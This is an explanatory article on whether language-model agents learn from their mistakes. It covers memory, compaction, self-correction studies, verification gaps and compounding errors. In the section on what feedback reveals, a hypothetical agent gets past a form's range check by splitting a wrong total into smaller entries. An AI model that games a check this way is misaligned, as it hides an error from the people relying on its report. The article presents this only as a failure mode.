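# Can language models learn from their own mistakes, and does learning from unchecked experience compound errors?

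## What does it mean for a language model to learn from a mistake?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, produces the next token (a word or part of a word), appends it to the text and repeats. With enough training, it can answer questions, write code and operate other software, but it also makes mistakes. A clerk who is told about misreading a column of figures will usually read it correctly the next day, whereas most language models start the next task with no trace of the error or the correction.

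A language model learns from a mistake when the error, or feedback on it, changes the model's later behaviour in a way that makes the error less likely. Researchers treat this as part of continual learning, which means making lasting improvements from a sequence of experiences without losing earlier abilities. How well a system can do this depends on where it stores its lessons and what kind of feedback it gets.

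### Weights, context and agents

A model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the model. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful outputs. The weights of a leading model normally stay frozen after release, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer. Telling a chatbot that its answer was wrong therefore doesn't change its weights.

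The context is the text the model can read while it produces its next output: the user's request, any accompanying documents, and the model's own earlier outputs. Its maximum length is called the context window. Text in the context can change the model's behaviour a good deal. If someone adds the line "electronics prices are in cents", the model will probably divide by 100 from then on, but if they delete the line, it has to guess again. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the context while the weights stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020, according to Transformer.

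An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a database or a web browser, and reads the results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". At each turn of the loop, the model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and appends the result to the context. A trajectory is the full record of actions and results in one attempt.

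Suppose a shop manager asks an agent for the total value of electronics sold in March. The agent has never worked with the shop's database. It finds a table of electronics orders with a column headed "prc", adds up the March rows and gets 1,284,500. The prices are in cents, so the correct total is $12,845, but the agent assumes they are in dollars and concludes that the total is $1,284,500.

The shop is invented, but *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains the same trap. It gives agents a database of Amazon product reviews with deliberately obscure column names. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices for the other product groups are in dollars.

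### Places to keep a lesson

Suppose the agent works out that the column is in cents. That lesson can stay in the context, go into a file or database outside the model, or end up in the weights. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls these working memory, explicit external memory and parametric memory.

The context is the easiest place to store a lesson, because anything the agent writes as it works is already there, but it is also the most short-lived. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each session starts with a fresh context window, so a lesson recorded only in the old context is lost.

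A lesson can also be lost before the session ends. Long tasks fill the context window, so agent software uses compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary. *RECAP* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The software instructs the agent to write a handoff summary of its progress, key observations and possible next steps, then builds a much shorter context around that summary, from which the agent continues. When the new context fills up, the agent summarises it again, including the previous summary. After several rounds, an early observation survives only if every summary has kept it.

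Compaction always discards something. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that it removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, and that the model chooses what to keep and may not choose the same way twice. *KVMem* (2026) states the underlying problem formally. Let $C(H)$ be the summary of a history $H$. If two different histories have the same summary, $C(H_1) = C(H_2)$, an agent with only the summary in its context cannot answer any question on which the histories differ. For example, one shop's price column might list a cable as 1299 and another's as 12.99. If both histories are summarized as "added up the price column for March", the summary omits the cable's price, which could have shown the unit.

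Worse, the summary may keep the guess and drop the evidence. Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest forms of compaction. In the shop, those results are the raw rows with the suspiciously expensive cable, while "March electronics sales: 1,284,500 dollars" looks like a finding worth keeping. The agent then works from the summary as if it were the trajectory itself, which is how *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction in general. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes tracing each summary entry to a tool output or to earlier stored memory, and deleting reasoning that can't be traced to either. The number 1,284,500 would pass this test, but the word "dollars" should fail because no tool output contained it.

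External memory is text that the software stores outside the model and later puts back into the context. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has two forms of it, instruction files that users write and notes that the model writes from users' corrections and preferences. The software loads both at the start of every conversation as context, so they influence what the model does but don't determine it. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A note lasts until someone deletes or overwrites it, but it helps only when the software loads it at the right moment. It can also remain in use after the model that wrote it has been replaced. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes such a store as knowledge that an organisation can give to any of its agents.

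A lesson stored in the weights takes up no room in the context and doesn't need to be retrieved. According to the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026), changes to the weights can persist across sessions, whereas a model's temporary internal state usually lasts only one session. More training can erase these changes through catastrophic forgetting, in which "learning new tasks sacrifices proficiency on old tasks" (Behrouz and Mirrokni, *Introducing Nested Learning*, 2025).

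A lesson in the context does not move into the weights by itself. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) argue in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models lack an effective way to make that transfer, so someone has to retrain the model. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that facts stored in the weights are hard to find and remove, and that each new one is expensive to add. It gives these drawbacks as the reason most deployed agents rely on memory stores that people can inspect.

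Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, is one exception. It retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into a reward signal, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it has not got worse. A cycle takes about five hours. This is learning from deployment, but each update draws on so many interactions that one manager's remark about cents would be a tiny fraction of the data.

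A single formula covers both notes and retraining. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on sequences of office tasks, writes it as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ is whatever the system keeps outside the weights (such as notes and saved procedures), $e_n$ is the experience available, and $U_n$ is the rule that turns experience into a new state. When the weights are frozen, $U_n$ changes only $s_n$. The formula applies whether or not the experience is accurate.

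A definition of learning that includes any change in $s_n$ seems more useful here than one limited to the weights, because an agent with a correct note about cents gets the April total right whether or not any weight has changed. Transformer takes the narrower view that learning at its core happens when the weights change, and that a model with a notebook cannot really learn from its mistakes. This view does draw attention to a real limit, which is that a note has to reach the context, and the model has to apply it, every time.

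### Within an attempt, on the next attempt, on later tasks

"The agent learned from its mistake" can describe quite different achievements, depending on how much time passes between the mistake and the improvement.

The agent may correct the error within the same attempt, using only its current context. Before reporting to the manager, it finds a phone cable listed at 1299, which seems too high for a cable, and divides the total by 100.

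A language model may do better on its next attempt at the same task. Suppose the manager rejects the report and the agent starts over. The agent needs to keep some information from the failed attempt, even if it is only the old conversation. But the lesson can be very narrow. An agent that has stored "the March total is 12,845 dollars" will pass the second time without having learned anything about the column.

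Or the agent may do better on later, related tasks. In May the manager asks for the average price of a keyboard. The stored March total doesn't help here, and the agent needs the general rule that electronics prices are in cents. In June she asks about office chairs, which this shop prices in dollars, so the agent also needs to know that the rule doesn't apply to them.

Systems can also be classed as stateless or stateful. A stateless system carries nothing over from earlier tasks. Asawa and colleagues write its behaviour on task $t$ as $\pi(x_t)$, a function of the task $x_t$ alone. They write a stateful system's behaviour as $\pi(x_t, H_{t-1})$, where $H_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier tasks and the scores they earned. The model may receive this history as one long context, as retrieved notes or in some other form. A stateless system can still catch the expensive cable in the middle of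 a task, but it cannot improve from one task to the next, so any rise in its scores must come from easier tasks or luck. This makes it a useful baseline. A system's gain is its score with experience minus its score without it.

Carrying something over is necessary for improvement but doesn't guarantee it. A stateful agent may keep notes that it never uses, or notes that are wrong.

### What feedback reveals

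To improve, the agent needs some sign that it went wrong. Feedback is verified when its source is independent of the model's opinion, such as a reliable test or a known answer. It is self-graded when the model, or a closely related one, judges the work. Often there is no feedback. In one of the tasks that Asawa and colleagues built, agents estimate survival rates for a fictional disease from a series of studies. They receive no score between rounds, so they can only compare the studies with one another.

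Some feedback falls between these categories. In *Continual Learning Exam*, another language model grades the agent, but it uses criteria and expected outcomes that human specialists wrote in advance, so the standard is independent of the agent.

The same benchmark separates feedback on submitted work from environment observations, which are the results an agent gets back whenever it acts. An error message is an environment observation. It is verified in the sense that it doesn't depend on the model's opinion, but it covers very little, because software returns an error only when an action breaks a rule that somebody programmed into it. In Asawa and colleagues' database, electronics products have no attributes table, so a query that asks for one fails at once. A query that adds up cents and labels the total as dollars still runs and returns a number, and the agent can easily take the lack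 of an error as a sign that the query was right.

The March task could end in three ways. In the first, the agent enters its total into the shop's reporting form, which rejects amounts above 100,000 dollars and returns the message "amount out of range". In the second, the form has no limit and accepts the total, and 1.3 million dollars looks plausible to an agent that doesn't know the shop's size. In the third, the manager replies that the correct figure is 12,845 dollars.

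| System | "Amount out of range" | Plausible wrong total, no complaint | Manager gives the right total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | May repair the report during the task; keeps nothing afterwards | Keeps nothing, not even the error | May repair the report if the task is still open; keeps nothing afterwards |
| Carries its context forward | The message and the attempted repair, until compaction or the end of the session | The wrong total and the reading behind it | The right total, and the factor of 100 if the agent worked it out |
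| Writes notes | An explanation of the message, which may be wrong | "Prices are in dollars" | "Electronics prices are in cents", or only the March figure, or "all prices are in cents" |
| Retrains its weights | A habit of checking units, or a habit of getting past the form | A stronger habit of misreading, if training counts the task as a success | A better reading of such columns, or a memorised figure |

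The error message shows that there is a mistake but not what it is. The agent might conclude that it had counted some orders twice, or it might split the total into thirteen smaller entries that the form accepts. Even the manager's correction verifies only the total. The agent still has to infer the lesson, and it could infer that "all prices are in cents," which fits the correction but is false for office chairs.

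The silent case is the one that can compound. The agent finishes the March report and writes in its notes: "Prices are in dollars. March electronics sales were 1,284,500." It guessed the unit while the rows that might have contradicted the guess were still in its context, but it recorded the guess as fact, without the rows. In the next session the software loads the note before the agent runs any queries, so the agent has no reason to check the unit again. It computes an April total of 1.3 million, which is close to the March figure and so seems to confirm the unit. Self-grading would not necessarily help, since a second copy of the model would see the same bare column heading and could make the same guess.

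Later the system may consolidate its records by rewriting several trajectories into shorter general lessons. A natural result would be "All prices in this database are in dollars", and the office chairs would seem to confirm it. By then the agent has learned in every mechanical sense, because it has kept a lesson, applies it consistently, and answers faster than it did in March. So for any system that learns from experience, we need to ask both whether the model can learn and whether what it learns is true.

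## Can a model find and fix an error in its own answer without being told?

Suppose nobody rejects the March report. The agent could still reread its work before sending it and change the total. This is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without any outside feedback. In the usual test, a model answers a question, gets its own answer back with an instruction to review it, and answers again. Nothing in the second prompt reveals whether the first answer was right. (Agents working through a long task also see results from their tools, so their repairs are a separate matter.)

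*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step, and producing a correct answer. In the shop, the agent would have to flag the total as wrong, trace the error to the unit, and divide by 100. If it only repeats the addition, it will get 1,284,500 again and won't detect the error.

### The arithmetic of a second pass

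Revision can also spoil an answer that was right. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $f$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

If a model corrects a fraction $c = 0.25$ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $f = 0.03$ of its right ones, revision raises a starting accuracy of 50% to $0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 61\%$, but lowers one of 90% to $0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 89.8\%$. Accuracy falls in the second case because the model has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. Revision helps only when the starting accuracy $a$ is below $c/(c+f)$, which here is about 89%.

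In real models too, the effect of revision on accuracy depends on how many answers were right at the start. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models with downloadable weights. On grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B, on yes/no reading questions from BoolQ, also fixed 35% of its wrong answers but changed only 5% of its right ones to wrong. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the large model's fell by 1.1, because the small model started with 17% of its answers right and the large one with 89%.

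Across the whole study, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Zhang also gave 11 models five different review instructions for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while forceful instructions to switch answers added more errors than corrections. So $c$ and $f$ depend on the task and prompt as well as the model.

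### Why early gains disappeared

By 2023 several papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on using the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. One of the methods was Reflexion, in which agents write notes about their failures. Under this stopping rule the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so $f$ is zero and accuracy cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, even a model that switched answers at random would improve.

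Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without the answer key. With the key, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Without it, the score fell to 38.1% after one round of review. The wrong options often looked relevant, and the request to review seems to have pushed the model towards them. On GSM8K, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 89.0% after two rounds without it. Without the key, all four models ended below their starting scores on every test, though most of those scores came from samples of 100 or 200 questions.

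The paper found two other sources of apparent gains. Some experiments gave the full requirements only in the request for revision. On one constrained writing task, a first prompt that included the requirements scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. Other experiments compared a single answer with a method that used many model calls. On GSM8K, copies of a model that debated each problem and produced nine responses in all scored 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. A fair test of self-correction therefore has to give the baseline the same amount of computation.

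Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find reasoning errors and whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning from Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, the model dropped "hypochlorite" halfway through sorting four words alphabetically. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. But when the researchers supplied the true location of the mistake, accuracy improved on all five tasks, so the models could often fix errors they could not find.

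Those were 2023 models, and newer models find simple errors more easily. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small model, found the exact faulty step in a non-trivial share of arithmetic and equation-solving exercises. But the researchers had planted a single error in each exercise, which is probably easier to spot than a misreading that affects every later step.

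### Do stronger models revise better?

Li found that the most accurate of three models fixed the smallest share of its own errors, which he calls an accuracy-correction paradox. He gave the models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each to revise its wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat, which was 94% accurate, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%). Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more calculation errors.

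That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were old models by 2026. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, which overlaps with the ranges for the other two. The models also classified their own errors. A strong model solves the easy problems, so its errors come from harder ones. Comparing skill at revision would require giving all three models the same mistakes to fix.

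In Li's test, GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions wrong. Claude did so for only 10% yet fixed 29%, perhaps by solving the problem again from scratch. The test included only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would score 100%, and the design cannot measure $f$. Li also had the models guess where their errors were and used the guesses as hints, which lowered the repair rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude by more than ten points. The abstract claims that hints hurt all models, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors with hints and five without. The lower repair rates are compatible with Tyen and colleagues' finding that true locations help, because a wrong guess can send the model back to a correct step.

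Newer models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model on logic, reasoning and word games. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which list conditions on a set of true/false variables and require the solver to choose values that satisfy every condition. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average.

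Stav and colleagues report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Dividing by the initial numbers of wrong and right answers gives $c$ and $f$:

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed ($c$) | Right answers spoiled ($f$) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 88.2% |
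| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions, multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard reasoning, short answers (Stav and colleagues) | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's revisions were almost perfect on SAT but did slightly more harm than good on the multiple-choice questions, so the task matters at least as much as the model. DeepSeek abandoned most of its right answers on expert questions, and its score rose only because it had so few to lose. That looks more like a second round of guessing than the repair of known errors.

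To find out what made a task suitable, the researchers had two language models rate 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle on how easy the answers were to check and how much reasoning they needed. Average gains rose with both ratings (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.54, respectively). Logic puzzles gained 16 points, while film recommendations lost 4. However, the study compared an answer plus a review only with a single answer, not with several independent attempts using the same amount of computation. The SAT review prompt also included an instruction to check every clause in turn, which the first prompt lacked. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation and a better procedure.

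Some apparent corrections may only be changes of format. If a model writes the right answer in a form that the grading program cannot read, the program marks it wrong, and a second pass that fixes the format then counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates format changes from real corrections and concludes that they account for most apparent self-correction effects in models of up to 12 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B's large gain in the table may be an example. Its starting score of 17% on school maths is suspiciously low, given that *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured 40% for Llama-3.1-8B on harder competition problems.

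### Training a model to revise

Training might produce self-correction where prompting doesn't reliably do so. One approach is to train the model to imitate examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the competition maths test MATH. Before training, a second attempt lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Training only on successful corrections made the drop slightly worse, since the examples never included a right answer that should be kept. When the researchers added such examples, the model mostly learned to keep its first answer, right or wrong. The best imitation method gained only 1.8 percentage points on the second attempt.

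"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" gives two reasons why training a model to correct itself can fail. Training changes the model's first answers, so a model that has learned to correct a fixed set of old mistakes may fail to correct its new ones. And the easiest way to score well over two attempts is to get the first one right and repeat it, which doesn't teach the model to revise.

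The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The first of its two stages rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model, so that the model can't succeed just by improving its first try. The second stage rewards both attempts, and adds a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Because the model practises on its current mistakes, the training examples don't go out of date as the model changes.

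After SCoRe training, a model's second attempts at MATH problems scored 4.4 points higher than its first, without outside feedback at the time of use. The original model's second attempts scored 11.2 points lower than its first, and the reported 15.6-point improvement in self-correction is the difference between these two changes. Because the training relied on an answer checker, SCoRe shows that a model can learn to revise its answers without outside help, but not that it can learn this skill without verified feedback.

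### What reflection does in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since become a standard way to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. This working often includes remarks such as "wait, let me check that", which look like self-correction.

When reasoning models reflect on an answer they have already reached, they usually confirm it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,427 pieces of working from each of eight reasoning models on five maths tests, examining everything that came after the first candidate answer. More than 90% of these later reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems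 than on hard ones, although hard problems need it more.

The same researchers trained two smaller models on reasoning that contained either one candidate answer or six. More reflection in the training data raised final accuracy by about 4 points, but 3.75 of those came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better corrections. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning exposes the model to several routes to the same answer.

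This method misses any error that a model corrects before it reaches a candidate answer, because the correction counts as part of the first try. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the working and found them in about 6% of more than a million samples. On maths problems, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model was right 28% of the time when it changed strategy and 66% when it didn't. Part of that difference could arise because models change strategy more often on difficult problems. But when the researchers compared a smaller Qwen model's attempts at the same problem, accuracy was still about 8 points lower in those with a change of strategy.

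Asking that smaller model to reconsider after it had finished worked better. The second pass fixed 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500, raising accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2% to 40.6%. In the formula, $c$ and $f$ were both about 23%, so accuracy rose because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones. A model that started at 66% with the same rates would fall to about 59%.

Larger reasoning models aren't clearly better at checking their finished answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checking after the answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's errors, all in formatting. QwQ, another open reasoning model, fixed none of its errors and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Stav and colleagues suggest that Gemini Pro gained little from a separate review because it may already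 correct itself while reasoning, but their experiment doesn't test this.

### When checking is easier than producing

Checking its own answer can help a model even though it receives no new information, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes work, but anyone who is offered 89 and 97 can multiply them. A model that guesses several pairs and multiplies each one can pick out the right pair.

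Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it by sampling 128 answers to each question, having a model score them and keeping those with the best scores. In simplified notation,

$$\text{gap}(m, v) = J(m_v) - J(m)$$

where $J(m)$ is the average accuracy of model $m$'s answers and $J(m_v)$ is the accuracy of those that remain after model $v$ has filtered them. In self-checking, $m$ and $v$ are the same model. The gap can be positive only if the answers differ in quality and the model's scores track that quality. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is nothing better for it to select.

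On maths, the smallest models in the study had no gap or a negative one, even though they solved some of the problems. With some scoring methods, the share of the possible improvement that models captured grew with model size. Most models gained nothing on factual retrieval. Most also gained nothing on problems beyond their own reasoning ability, which makes sense because a model that can't follow a proof can't check it either.

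The result for facts needs a qualification. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other material, recognition faded more slowly than recall. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores. The gap between recognition and recall appears with half-learned facts. There is no gap on facts a model knows well, or on facts it has barely seen, which it can neither recall nor recognise.

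Even there, recognition may not help much with self-correction. Davidson and colleagues asked the models to reject false answers supplied from outside, but a model's own wrong answer is one it already treated as likely. After training had replaced an old fact with a new one, the models produced the new fact but accepted both as true, so this kind of check would let an outdated answer through.

For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many acceptable answers, a model needs to produce only one, but a checker must be able to tell any of them from an answer that narrowly fails. Recommending films may be one such task.

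In the March report, the agent can easily add up the column again, but this won't reveal the mistake, which is in the unit. Catching that is harder because the agent needs a clue, such as the overpriced cable, and a summary may already have removed it.

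## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

An agent that misses a mistake keeps working with it in its context, which may make later steps more likely to fail. Even if it doesn't, each extra step is another chance to go wrong. Both effects lower success rates on longer tasks, so they are easy to confuse.

### When errors only add up

In the simplest model, every step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. The longest task it can complete with success rate $s$ is

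$$H_s = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this formula that a gain in accuracy that barely shows on a short test can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew the opposite conclusion at a New York University debate in 2023. In his summary, $e$ is the probability that any generated token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. He argued that training can reduce $e$ but not eliminate the problem, and that eliminating it would require models that don't generate text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it.

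LeCun's slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The assumption fails in the shop, where a hundred answers depend on one decision about whether the electronics prices are in dollars or cents. An agent that reads them as dollars gets every electronics total wrong, while one that reads them as cents can get them all right.

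When one mistake makes the next more likely, perfect runs can be more common than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong over many runs of 100 steps. If the errors are independent, about 37% of runs contain none. If the errors all fall in one run out of every hundred, that run is wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect.

The formula also assumes that a model can't reach a correct answer after a wrong token, but the agent in the shop could still correct its total before reporting it. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the mathematics but disputes the assumptions that errors occur at a constant rate, are independent and can't be corrected. If any one of these assumptions fails, the decline can be much slower than predicted, depending partly on how often agents correct their mistakes.

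Even if LeCun's assumptions held, $e$ could be too small to matter for many tasks. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single answer while staying right at least 80% of the time. With thinking, where a model writes out its working before answering, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's score would require 99.99% accuracy per step. If its true accuracy was lower, it must have corrected some of its errors, or the errors must have clustered in a few of the runs.

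### Do agents fail faster as a task goes on?

The same model can describe agents on more realistic work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and compared their success rates with how long the tasks took people. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure (the "hazard rate" in survival analysis) for each minute a person would need fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two.

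If an agent's hazard rate is constant, it has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. On a task twice as long, it succeeds a quarter of the time. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be $\ln(0.8)/\ln(0.5)$, or 32%, of its half-life. METR's estimates of these two lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

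He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls during a task if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. Hamilton estimated that $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. These estimates suggest that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, which is the opposite of what compounding errors would produce.

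However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on the hard half of the tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. Its success rate falls by about a fifth between one-hour and two-hour tasks, from 73% to 58%. It falls by about a fifth again between four-hour and eight-hour tasks, from 45% to 36%, but this drop is spread over four extra hours instead of one. The agent seems to get more reliable as it works because most of its successes on longer tasks come from the easy half, although its hazard rate never changes within a task.

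Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve with $k$ below 1 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rate changes as an agent works. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, two one-hour successes are more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard rate in any model. For the five strongest models in the older data release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, runs from different batches suggested that it rises.

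That is weak evidence for compounding errors. In the newer release, only three of five strong models showed the same pattern in runs from different batches. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed, none of ten models did. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is no harder per minute than a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder per minute, agents will fail faster on them even if no mistake affects the next step. Success rates alone can't separate these explanations, so we need to look at what happens after a mistake.

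### Drifting into unfamiliar situations

Research on robots offers one reason why one mistake might make another more likely. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. Recordings of a good driver mostly show a car near the middle of its lane. If the program makes a small steering error and ends up on the verge, it has few examples of how to get back.

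Let $\epsilon$ be the program's error rate in the situations the expert encountered, and $T$ the number of steps. If the error rate stayed at $\epsilon$ everywhere, the program would make $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$.

The square appears because a longer task gives the program more chances to make its first mistake and also leaves more steps to get wrong afterwards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the reasoning. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and a program that is completely lost from then on gets all $T-t+1$ remaining steps wrong, counting the current one. The expected number of mistakes is therefore

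$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

when $\epsilon T$ is small. With an error rate of 0.1%, such a program makes about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. Independent errors would produce 0.1 and 0.2.

This calculation assumes that one mistake takes the program outside the expert's situations, that its training is useless there, and that it never gets back. The bound is tight because such tasks exist, but it describes the worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows when the extra cost grows only linearly with the length of the task. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, provided that $\epsilon$ now measures errors in the situations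 the program itself gets into. If the expert could undo any mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

The researchers proposed a method called DAgger to lower the error rate in those situations. The program acts, the expert says what the program should have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains on these answers along with the old recordings. In the driving example, the program is now trained on what to do when the car is on the verge as well as in the lane.

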